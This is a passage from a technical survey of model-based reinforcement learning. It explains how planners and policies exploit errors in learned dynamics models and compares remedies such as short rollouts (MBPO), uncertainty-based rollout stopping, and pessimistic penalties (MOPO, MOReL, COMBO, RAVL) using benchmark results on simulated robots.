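Every type of model failed on the humanoid. The planner's predictions were too optimistic at nearly every step, and its plans had the humanoid floating in mid-air. This result is less informative about ensembles, because the models' predictions for the humanoid went badly wrong even without a planner exploiting their errors. The ball-and-cup game is stronger evidence, because the same models were good enough there that planning with them earned nearly as much reward as planning with the simulator. Lutter and colleagues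 concluded that ensembles are "not sufficient to prevent model exploitation" and suggested including the planner in the model's training.

### A stronger search and a penalty for unfamiliar plans

Boney and colleagues kept the same model but changed the search method from CEM to Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks. CEM only samples plans and compares their scores, while Adam uses the gradient of the predicted return to adjust every action at once to raise that return. They expected this more efficient search to exploit a model more easily.

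The first experiment used a model of a simulated chemical reactor, trained on about half a million steps of data from an existing controller. The task was to increase production quickly by adjusting three valves. The Adam optimizer produced a plan with abrupt valve movements, which met the targets in the model but exceeded the pressure limit in the simulator. Exploitation can therefore occur even with a large dataset and few controls.

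When a plan was optimised on the half-cheetah using models trained on five episodes, its predicted return stayed high while its true return fell. The gap was much larger with Adam than with CEM. On the cart-pole, where the model was accurate after a few episodes, neither optimiser exploited it noticeably.

They then trained three PETS ensembles for 300 episodes each on the half-cheetah and tested them with different planners. The ± figures show the spread of the returns:

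| Planner | Average return |
|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| CEM with penalty | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | failed completely |
| Adam with penalty | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Adam alone chose actions that made the simulated robot unstable, even though it planned with the same ensembles as CEM. So PETS's good results depended partly on its search being too weak to find some of the models' errors. Replanning can make model exploitation worse, because each new search usually starts from the previous solution and continues optimising it.

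The penalty comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove random noise from short stretches of recorded states and actions. In theory, the best denoiser changes an input x to

g(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x),

where σ is the size of the noise and p is the probability density of the noisy data. The correction points towards more familiar data, and is usually large for inputs unlike any in the recordings. Boney and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the squared correction, ‖g(x) − x‖², from the predicted return. In the reactor, the plan found with this penalty reached the target in about ten hours, much faster than the original controller, and the predictions stayed close to what happened.

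The table averages only 15 episodes per planner, which is few for measuring a difference of 2,000 when returns vary by about 3,000. Adam's complete failure is therefore stronger evidence than CEM's improvement. The penalty also discouraged exploration. When Boney and colleagues used it to train a half-cheetah from scratch, the agent learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten and never matched PETS's final performance. Adding random noise to its actions improved the later results.

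In theory, the denoising penalty suits Adam better than CEM, because the denoiser's correction gives Adam a direction of improvement but doesn't always rank unfamiliar plans correctly, as CEM requires. For example, the correction can be zero at an unlikely point halfway between two clusters of data, because there is familiar data in both directions. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, replaced the denoiser with a network that estimates how unlikely each transition is. With the PETS ensembles, this gave CEM a return of 13,052, hardly different from the 12,967 with the denoiser. The advantage was clearer when they trained agents from scratch.

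### Better predictions and worse control

Making models more accurate by the usual measure may not solve the problem. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded next states, while the planner maximises reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called this difference objective mismatch and questioned whether likelihood is the right measure of a model's accuracy.

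The training objective averages over all recorded transitions, so two models can have the same average accuracy even if one makes its errors in situations that never matter and the other makes them just as a pole is about to fall. The average also excludes situations missing from the data, which are the ones a planner is most likely to exploit.

Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 cart-pole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models trained with PETS. They measured the correlation between each model's likelihood on a dataset and the reward its planner earned. A perfect relationship would give a correlation of 1:

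| Data used to measure likelihood | Cart-pole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Behaviour of PETS during training | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

A model's accuracy across the whole state space is a poor predictor of control performance, perhaps because a good controller visits only a small part of that space. Accuracy on expert behaviour was a better predictor for the cart-pole, but almost useless for the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah's rewards fell into two groups because in early trials the robot sometimes got into a position it could not recover from.

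The mismatch between model error and reward also appeared during training. On the cart-pole task, the reward peaked and then fell, while the error on held-out data was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the training data. This happened with both single networks and ensembles, so stopping when the held-out error was lowest would not have chosen the model with the highest reward.

Lambert and colleagues also searched for an accurate model that leads to poor control. They started with a cart-pole model whose planner earned a reward of 176, and adjusted only the last layer, which held about 1% of the model's parameters. The search lowered the reward to 98 while slightly improving the likelihood on held-out data. Ordinary training would not necessarily find such a model, but the experiment shows that a model with a good likelihood can still lead to poor control.

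Lutter and colleagues found similar mismatches with another measure of accuracy. Training on errors over three to five predicted steps improved planning. Training over longer sequences reduced the prediction error further but lowered the reward on two of the tasks. In the ball-and-cup game, only models with a coarse time step earned a high reward, although their prediction error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. The ball's exact path after a collision matters little in this game, as long as the ball cannot pass through the cup.

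As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to transitions near the best known trajectory. This improved learning from small datasets on the cart-pole task, but it requires knowing a near-optimal trajectory in advance. Training on data too close to that trajectory also made control worse, because the model had not learned what happens after small deviations. They thought training the model directly to maximize the reward its planner earns would be a more complete solution in theory, but existing methods for doing this had been hard to scale to complex systems.

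## MBPO and short rollouts from real states

Compounding error grows with the length of a rollout, so one remedy is to run the model for only a few steps at a time. But many tasks require looking hundreds of steps ahead. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) separated the length of the rollout from the length of the task. Their algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), starts rollouts from states the agent has visited in the real environment. A value function, which estimates the expected return from a state, accounts for the rewards after the rollout ends.

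ME-TRPO and similar methods start each rollout at the beginning of an episode. To learn what to do at step 500, they need a model that can predict the previous 500 steps. MBPO can start from a recorded state at step 500 and predict only the next few steps. Janner and colleagues call this a branched rollout, and note that the original Dyna algorithm used branches of length one.

### The algorithm

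MBPO repeats four steps:

1. Fit an ensemble of models to all the real transitions collected so far.
2. Take one action in the real environment and store the result.
3. Pick 400 stored states at random and run the model for k steps from each, with the current policy choosing the actions.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated transitions, then return to step 2. After 1,000 real actions, return to step 1.

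The ensemble has seven Gaussian networks of the kind used in PETS, and they predict the reward as well as the next state. As in ME-TRPO, a randomly chosen network makes each prediction.

MBPO trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two kinds of network together. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s. For a simulated transition from s to s′ with reward r, the critic's target is roughly r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's next action. The actor is the policy, and it learns to favour actions with high Q-values while keeping some randomness. Because the target includes the critic's estimate for s′, even a one-step rollout can train the policy to account for rewards far in the future.

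Short branches make exploitation harder because the policy has only a few steps to steer the model away from real states. In the Doom model, a controller had up to 2,100 steps to find a way to extinguish fireballs.

Short rollouts mainly prevent drift into states unlike any real ones. Errors can still build up through the critic. If the model overstates every reward by 0.01 and the critic learns only from simulated data, the critic's value estimates will be too high by 0.01/(1−γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.99.

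### Three bounds on the true return

Janner and colleagues tried to derive the right rollout length from theory. Their bounds use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The policy shift ε_π is the largest distance, over all states, between the action distributions of the new policy and the data-collecting policy. The model error ε_m is the distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits at a given time step, and taken at the time step where this average is largest.

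For rollouts that run for the whole task, the true return η(π) and the predicted return η̂(π) satisfy

η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − [2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π/(1−γ)],

where r_max is the largest possible reward. If a policy update raises the predicted return by more than the bracketed penalty, the true return must improve too.

If γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model error is 0.01 and the policy has not changed, the penalty is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.01² = 198. No policy can earn more than 1/(1−γ) = 100, so the bound guarantees nothing, even with a model that is 99% right by this measure. The proof adds 0.01 per step to the distance between predicted and real states, and it keeps adding after 100 steps, when the distance has already reached its largest possible value of 1.

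For branched rollouts of k steps, the bound is

η(π) ≥ η_branch(π) − 2r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)].

Here η_branch is the return when the old policy acts in the real environment up to the branch and the new policy then acts in the model. Longer branches reduce the error from relying on the old policy's states, but they add model error. Going from k to k+1 steps lowers the bracketed expression by γ^k ε_π/(1−γ), which is never more than ε_π/(1−γ), and raises it by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ). The increase is at least twice the decrease, so the bound, taken literally, is best at k = 0, which means not using the model.

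The term 2ε_π in that cost comes from a worst-case assumption about how badly the model does on the new policy's behaviour. Janner and colleagues replaced it with ε_m′, the model error under the new policy:

η(π) ≥ η_branch(π) − 2r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1−γ)² + γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) + k ε_m′/(1−γ)].

An extra step now helps as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m′. With γ at 0.99, a policy shift of 0.1 and a largest reward of 1, the best rollout lengths are:

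| Model error under the new policy | Best rollout length | Penalty at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.09 | 11 | 1,989 |
| 0.05 | 69 | 1,690 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 658 |

The model is worth using only if its error under the new policy is smaller than the policy shift. But every penalty in the table is far above the maximum return of 100, so this bound doesn't guarantee improvement either. The best rollout length depends only on the ratio of model error to policy shift, so if both were 100 times smaller, the third row would still give 69 steps, but the penalty would fall to about 17.

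To justify using ε_m′, Janner and colleagues measured how a model's error grows as the policy changes. They trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error on each new policy. The error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. They therefore approximated ε_m′ as ε_m plus a measured slope times ε_π. For example, with ε_m = 0.01 and ε_π = 0.1, a slope of 0.8 gives the 0.09 in the table and a slope of 0.4 gives 0.05. The worst-case assumption is equivalent to a slope of 2.

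They measured the policy change as a KL divergence and the model's error as its training loss, so the slopes they found can't be put directly into the formula. The experiment supports using the model for some nonzero number of steps, but it doesn't determine that number. They chose MBPO's rollout lengths separately for each task.

### Benchmark results

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on standard simulated robots, with full episodes of 1,000 steps and five runs per task. On the Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time on the one-legged Hopper and 40 minutes on the two-legged Walker2d. Its final performance was close to that of the best model-free methods, and it learned faster than the other model-based methods tested, including PETS.

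MBPO updates its policy far more often per real step than SAC normally does, but this alone doesn't explain MBPO's faster learning on the Hopper. With as many updates and no model, SAC learned only slightly faster there than usual.

They compared several rollout lengths on the Hopper:

| Rollout length | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, rising to 15 between epochs 20 and 100 | best |
| 1 throughout | kept much of the benefit |
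| 200 | worse than shorter rollouts, though the model was still fairly accurate |
| 500 | too inaccurate for effective learning |

An epoch here is 1,000 real steps. Rollouts stayed at a single step on some other tasks and grew to 25 steps on others. The success of single-step rollouts suggests that much of MBPO's advantage comes from trying new actions in familiar states, with little need to look ahead.

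"When to Trust Your Model" also tested for model exploitation directly. It took a policy trained on the Hopper task, recorded a 450-step run in the real environment, and replayed the same actions 1,000 times in the model. The predictions spread out over time and lost the regular hopping motion. The policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and the model tended to underestimate the true return on Hopper and the other tasks.

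The correlation is weak evidence, because running totals of mostly positive rewards rise together anyway. The underestimation is more informative, since the model should overestimate the return of a policy that exploits it. Janner and colleagues concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough. They did not run the same test on policies trained with 200-step or 500-step rollouts, so it is unclear how much of this result is due to short rollouts and how much to the ensemble.

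### Stopping where the model is uncertain

MBPO's schedule relies on the model improving at about the same rate everywhere. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) objected in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* that the model's accuracy depends on where a rollout goes. A rollout may stay near the training data for a long time if the robot is walking normally, but leave it at once if the robot starts to fall.

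The MACURA algorithm measures how much the ensemble's predicted distributions disagree at each step, and ends the rollout once the disagreement passes a threshold. It calculates the threshold from the first step of every rollout, which starts from a real state. It takes the 95th percentile of disagreement across these first steps, averages it over training, and multiplies it by a scaling factor. It also caps rollouts at ten steps, because small errors still add up.

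MACURA learned much faster than MBPO on the simulated humanoid and the Ant, and its final performance was often better than SAC's. Some of this advantage probably comes from exploration, because in the main comparison MACURA added random noise to its actions in the real environment and MBPO did not. Without the noise, MACURA did substantially worse on the humanoid.

On the humanoid, training became unstable when the scaling factor was either high or low. A high value let the policy exploit the model. The instability at low values surprised Frauenknecht and colleagues, who suggest that very strict limits leave the critic with too narrow a range of data, causing it to overfit.

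In *COPlanner*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to keep rollouts from entering uncertain regions, where model errors could mislead the policy. At each simulated step, the policy proposes several actions. COPlanner simulates a few steps ahead for each one and picks the action with the highest predicted reward minus a penalty for disagreement. In the real environment, it adds the disagreement as a bonus instead, so that the agent seeks out uncertain regions and collects useful data there.

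Adding COPlanner to existing methods nearly doubled their sample efficiency. Performance rose by 32.8% on benchmark tasks from OpenAI Gym. On the DeepMind Control Suite, another benchmark, it rose by 16.9% when the agent observed the robot's joints directly and by 9.6% when it learned from images.

A year after MACURA, *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) examined the noise that an ensemble adds to its own rollouts. Switching between networks that disagree makes the simulated states vary more than real ones. The paper's method, Infoprop, estimates how much of the spread comes from disagreement and removes that part from the simulated states. It also keeps a running total of the information lost to model error, and stops the rollout when the loss in a single step or the total exceeds a limit.

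Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps. On the Hopper, its simulated data stayed closer to the real data than the data from MBPO's 11-step rollouts did. Infoprop learned much faster than MBPO on several tasks and at least matched MACURA. On the humanoid, however, training was unstable, and Frauenknecht and colleagues think the most likely cause is again an overfitting critic.

Infoprop assumes that the networks' errors average out to zero. Like MACURA and COPlanner, it relies on disagreement between the networks to reveal errors. None of the three can directly detect an error that all the networks share, which may be what happened in the ball-and-cup game.

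### Failures in the DeepMind Control Suite

Most of the evidence for MBPO came from Gym. The DeepMind Control Suite has similar robots and uses the same physics engine, but its rewards and rules for ending an episode differ. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran MBPO with single-step rollouts on both. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. On six of 15 DeepMind tasks, it never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned those six with the same settings. ALM, a different algorithm that also trains its policy on simulated experience, failed on the same six.

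On the six failed tasks, the model's predictions were poor even for a single step. Its error settled above 25% of the size of the correct answer, and above 100% on the two hopper tasks. In Gym, the error settled well below 25%, even though the model also had to predict the reward there. Compounding error can't explain the failures, because every rollout was one step long.

In these failures, the critic overestimated returns only on the quadruped tasks. Elsewhere it either predicted almost no return or underestimated returns enormously, so most of the failures were not exploitation in the usual sense. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that underestimation is harder to correct than overestimation, because the agent avoids the actions it underrates.

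They tried larger models, different training schedules, limits on the critic's output and periodic resets of the networks. None solved the problem on every task. Replacing the model with the real simulator helped, but MBPO still didn't learn faster than SAC on four of the six tasks in that test. They concluded that the gap was fundamental.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) largely overturned that conclusion in their next paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*. They traced most of the failures, of which they now counted seven, to two details of how MBPO trains its model. The first is the difference in scale between states and rewards. The model learns to predict both together, so when the state values are much larger, errors in the reward hardly affect the training loss. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards close to zero even when the real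 ones were not. Simulated data made up 95% of each training batch, so the critic learned to assign low values to all the humanoid's actions.

MBPO's model also predicts the change in the state, which made its predictions on the same humanoid task much more uncertain than when it predicted the next state directly. Neither rescaling the targets nor predicting the next state directly was enough alone, but together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks while keeping its results in Gym.

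MACURA and the earlier M2AC, which filters out uncertain predictions, also failed to learn the standing task until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil made the same two changes. Uncertainty checks probably missed the problem because badly scaled rewards can cause all the networks to make the same wrong prediction.

The two hopper tasks remained unsolved. Removing a contact sensor from the robot's observations let MBPO match SAC on one of them. The sensor's reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and a single Gaussian can't represent such a jump well.

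### Rollout length in newer work

*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) keeps uncertain transitions but gives them less weight when training the critic. Each of its seven models takes random noise as an extra input, so it can predict several distinct outcomes for the same action, such as a foot slipping or holding. A transition's weight is 1/(1 + σ), where σ is the spread of all the predictions for it, so a spread of 1 halves its influence. Uncertainty usually grows along a rollout, so later steps tend to count for less.

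On a DeepMind task where a humanoid has to run, WIMLE's performance improved as rollouts went from one step to four and then six, and did not drop at eight. Without the weights, the agent learned more slowly and sometimes did worse early in training than an agent with no model. Across 40 tasks, WIMLE matched or beat strong model-free methods, so the failures in the DeepMind suite are not inherent to training on simulated data. Aghabozorgi and colleagues still had to choose the rollout length separately for each task.

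Another approach avoids feeding the model its own predictions. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, trained a model that takes the current latent state and a short sequence of actions and predicts all the resulting states at once. Its error still grew with length, but more slowly than that of a step-by-step model. Among the lengths they tried, two and four steps worked best, and performance fell at five. Compounding is therefore only part of the difficulty, since predicting further ahead is harder even without it.

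Much longer rollouts have worked in other settings. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps for training robot policies that take images and language as input, and finds that 50 steps works best.

Offline learning gives another reason to prefer long rollouts. The critic has to estimate the return remaining after a rollout ends, and no new data can correct its errors. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and 0.37 after 100. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) therefore uses an uncertainty threshold to find the longest reliable rollout, whereas earlier methods used such thresholds mainly to keep rollouts short.

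*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) tests models that predict the result of a chunk of 1, 5, 10 or 25 actions at a time. Increasing the chunk size up to 10 actions reduced the model's error and improved the policy, most clearly in rollouts of 50 and 100 steps. Chunks of 25 reduced the error further but did not improve the policy, because learning to choose 25 actions at once is much harder.

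## MOPO, MOReL and penalties for uncertainty

Model exploitation is hardest to deal with in offline reinforcement learning, because the agent cannot try an overrated action and correct the model. When an agent can collect new data, many algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage such trials. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual offline approach as the reverse, subtracting a penalty that grows with uncertainty and accepting that the policy will avoid some good regions.

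A fixed dataset also gives the policy search more opportunity to exploit model errors. An offline policy trains against the same model throughout, whereas MBPO and ME-TRPO keep refitting theirs. To outperform the behaviour in the data, the offline policy must depart from it.

Two groups published remedies in May 2020. Both change the model so that uncertain regions look bad to the planner.

### MOPO's penalised reward

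Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, began by working out how far a model's errors can inflate a policy's predicted return. Suppose a policy runs in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment after that. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected return only through a single prediction. Adding up these changes gives the whole gap between the predicted return η̂(π) and the true return η(π):

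η̂(π) − η(π) = γ E[Σ γ^t G(s_t, a_t)].

The sum is over the steps t of a rollout in the model. G(s, a) is the average true value of the next state the model predicts, minus the average true value of the real next state. A prediction error therefore adds nothing to the sum if the predicted state is as valuable as the real one.

Nobody knows the true values, but they have a limit. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no value exceeds r_max/(1−γ), so G is at most r_max/(1−γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions. Now assume an error estimate u(s, a) that is never smaller than this distance. MOPO trains the policy in the model with the reward

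r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where λ = γ r_max/(1−γ).

Under that assumption, a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its true return, so exploiting an error no longer pays. The policy π̂ with the highest penalised return also satisfies

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λ ε_u(π)

for every policy π, where ε_u(π) is the total discounted value of u along π's rollouts in the model. If π is the policy that collected the data, u should be small along its path, so MOPO should do nearly as well as the data. It can do much better if some good policy stays where the model is accurate.

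Like MBPO's bounds, this one guarantees little in practice. If γ is 0.99 and the maximum reward is 1, λ is 99. Even if u is only 0.01 everywhere, the penalty is then 0.99 per step, which cancels almost all the reward a policy could get. Yu and colleagues therefore tuned λ as a hyperparameter.

MOPO's estimate of u is also a heuristic. It is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state and reward, and nothing guarantees that it exceeds the true error. PETS used this predicted standard deviation to represent aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, says that MOPO-style methods typically base the penalty on disagreement between models. Disagreement is a more natural sign of missing data, but the original MOPO experiments included it only as a variant.

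### MOReL's halt state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divided all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions is guaranteed to be at most α. They then built a pessimistic model with one extra state, HALT:

- From a known pair, the next state comes from the learned model, and the reward is the usual one.
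- From an unknown pair, the next state is always HALT.
- Once in HALT, the agent stays there and receives a reward of −κ at every step.

In the practical version of MOReL, four networks predict the next state, and a state-action pair counts as unknown if the largest distance between any two predictions exceeds a threshold.

Let rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and set κ to R_max. If the starting states are known and the planner finds the best policy in the pessimistic model, that policy's true return falls short of the best possible by at most

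4γR_max α/(1−γ)² + 2R_max/(1−γ) · E[γ^T],

where T is the time at which the optimal policy first takes an unknown action. More data brings α towards zero. The last term shrinks only if the data also cover more of what the optimal policy does. With γ at 0.99 and R_max at 1, it is about 73 if the optimal policy leaves the known region at step 100, and only 1.3 if it leaves at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues also constructed environments where no offline algorithm could do much better, so in the worst case this cost comes from the dataset and would affect any method.

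Both guarantees depend on assumptions that nobody can check from the dataset. MOPO needs an error estimate that is never too low, and MOReL needs a detector that never labels a badly predicted pair as known. Disagreement between networks cannot provide such a detector if the networks all make the same error, as may have happened in the ball-and-cup game.

### How the size of the penalty decides

In the earlier example, 100 familiar plans are worth 1 and 100 unfamiliar plans are worth 0, with model errors that have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 respectively. If the planner is given these standard deviations and subtracts λ times the relevant one from each prediction, the highest score is about 1.25 − 0.1λ for a familiar plan and about 2.5 − λ for an unfamiliar one. These scores are equal when λ is about 1.4.

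| λ | Chance of picking an unfamiliar plan | Average true return of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.00 |

A penalty of 3 solves the problem, but it can also rule out good plans. If we add one unfamiliar plan that really does return 3, and the model predicts this correctly, the planner prefers it to the familiar plans only when λ is below about 1.9. At that level, the penalty still fails to rule out some of the worthless plans.

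The result also depends heavily on the uncertainty estimate. If the estimate for the unfamiliar plans were 0.2 instead of 1, the planner would still choose a worthless plan more than 99% of the time with a λ of 3. A λ of about 12.5 would be needed just to make the two kinds of plan even.

In MOReL, by contrast, a threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 1 rules out every unfamiliar plan, however high the prediction. Yu and colleagues saw MOPO's softer penalty as an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky steps, if the gain is large enough, and then return to familiar states.

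### Results with and without the penalty

Both groups used D4RL, a collection of offline datasets. For each of three simulated robots (the half-cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), D4RL has data from a random policy, a half-trained policy ("medium"), an agent's whole training history ("mixed" or "medium-replay"), and a mixture that includes expert data ("medium-expert"). A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

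Averaged over the 12 datasets, MOPO scored 36.7, imitation of the recorded actions 25.1, unmodified MBPO 23.5, and SAC 4.1. MOPO did badly on some of the data that should have been easiest. On the Hopper medium-expert data, it scored 23.7, against 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for imitation. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance when the dataset contains it.

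MOPO was stronger on tasks that differed from the ones in the data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it had to jump as well. In a similar test, the Ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. They ran both tasks and two of the D4RL datasets with and without the penalty, and on two of the four they could also use the model's true error as the penalty. The ± figures show the spread between runs:

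| Task | MOPO | No penalty | Penalty from true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mixed data | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,409 ± 429 | 6,984 ± 148 |
| Walker2d, mixed data | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,421 ± 359 | not available |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | 4,017 ± 144 | −981 ± 5,625 | 3,819 ± 136 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,531 ± 137 | 19 ± 49 | not available |

On the ordinary half-cheetah data, the penalty made results steadier but no better on average. On the two new tasks, MOPO succeeded only with the penalty, and it beat the best recorded episodes, which scored 1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for the Ant. This fits the idea that a penalty matters most when the policy has to move far from the data. The Ant also succeeded at an angle of 45 degrees, but failed at 60 and 90.

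MOReL averaged 64.4 on D4RL and MOPO averaged 36.7, but part of the gap arises because MOReL used a later version of the datasets, recorded from better policies. A more useful comparison is with planning in the unmodified model, which at first matched several model-free offline methods. On the Hopper, half-cheetah and Walker2d, its performance could then fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates, while MOReL's kept rising almost steadily. The return in MOReL's pessimistic model never went far above the true return, as the theory predicts.

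### Do the penalties track the model's errors?

A year after MOPO, an overlapping group of researchers tested its uncertainty estimate in *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021). On the jumping and angled-running tasks, the estimate predicted the model's true error poorly.

COMBO penalises the critic directly and needs no uncertainty estimate. In the simplest case, where the critic stores a separate value for each state and action, every update subtracts

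β (ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)) / d_f(s, a)

from the usual target. Here ρ is how often the pair appears in the policy's rollouts in the model, d is how often it appears in the dataset, and d_f is how often it appears in the mixture of real and simulated data used for training. Pairs that are common in the model but rare in the data lose value, and pairs that are common in the data gain it. For a large enough β, the critic's average estimate over the starting states is no higher than the true value. COMBO therefore still has a penalty size to choose, and the β that theory requires can be large.

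COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task and 2,777 on angled running. In a third task, a robot arm had to learn to close a door from data that rewarded opening it. COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, MOPO 66% and MOReL 43%.

Poor uncertainty estimates may not be the main reason for this improvement. In the MOPO ablation above, a penalty based on the true error did slightly worse on the jumping task than one based on the supposedly unreliable estimate. If poor estimates were limiting MOPO on that task, using the true error should have improved its results.

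Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made a broader comparison of six penalties. They trained policies in a model without any penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They replayed these policies' simulated steps in the real simulator and checked whether each penalty was high where the model was wrong. The rank correlations were:

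| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other recorded data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The ensemble's standard deviation, which combines the networks' predicted spreads with the disagreement between them, did best, but only slightly. The difference between the first two columns is larger. On the half-cheetah, every penalty became less reliable on the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. Two other penalties, both based on the likelihoods or distributions of individual networks, had almost no correlation with the error there.

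The same experiments suggested that penalties and short rollouts are partly substitutes. Errors came in spikes rather than simply growing along a rollout, and the model often returned to plausible states after a spike. A penalty that catches the spikes therefore makes longer rollouts usable. MOPO used rollouts of at most five steps and λ values of 1 or 5. When Lu and colleagues tuned the settings for each dataset, several of the best settings used rollouts of more than 40 steps, and λ went as high as 39. The average D4RL score rose from 34.2 to 65.2.

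Such tuning usually relies on test runs in the real environment, which an offline method is not supposed to need. Yu and colleagues criticized earlier work, including MOPO and MOReL, on these grounds, and chose COMBO's settings from the offline data alone. The fairer result from Lu and colleagues is therefore the score of 49.0 they got with a single configuration for every dataset: 20-step rollouts, the ensemble's standard deviation, and a λ that adjusts itself during training.

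### Failure with a perfect model

If penalties work by protecting the policy from model errors, a model without errors should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator. They kept everything else the same, including short rollouts from states in the dataset. With no uncertainty left, the penalties of MOPO and similar methods all become zero, so one experiment covers them all. The table gives average scores over three datasets per robot for MOBILE, a later penalty method, and for RAVL, their own:

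| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

They traced the failure to the last state of each rollout. In a rollout of k steps, the final state appears only as a next state, so the critic's estimate for it is used in a target but is never trained. This does no harm if other rollouts pass through the same state earlier. But some states take exactly k steps to reach from the dataset under any policy. The critic's estimates for these "edge-of-reach" states can be anything, and the policy learns to reach the states whose estimates happen to be too high. The overestimates then spread backwards through the critic's targets and grow without limit.

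A simple test supports this account. An agent learned to move around a plane with exactly known dynamics, training on 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. Its value estimates exploded, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states used in training, fixed the problem completely.

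The same thing seems to happen with learned models on D4RL. When Sims and colleagues trained on Walker2d data without a penalty, the critic's values became so large that only rewards of around 100 million per step could have justified them. The model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones. So the policy was mostly exploiting the critic, while the model's predictions were roughly right. Penalties still help because uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, which is also where edge-of-reach states are likely to be.

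RAVL drops the penalty for model uncertainty and instead trains several critics. Each critic's training target uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The critics' estimates differ most for states they were never trained on, so taking the minimum lowers the value of edge-of-reach states in particular.

Because MOPO uses short rollouts, its failures without the penalty could come from model errors, edge-of-reach states or both. MOReL's ablation is probably better evidence of model exploitation, since *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that MOReL is meant to work without severely shortened rollouts. Sims and colleagues point out that models for the main D4RL tasks are very accurate. Where models are less accurate, both problems could matter, and RAVL can be combined with an uncertainty penalty.

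### The case against pessimism

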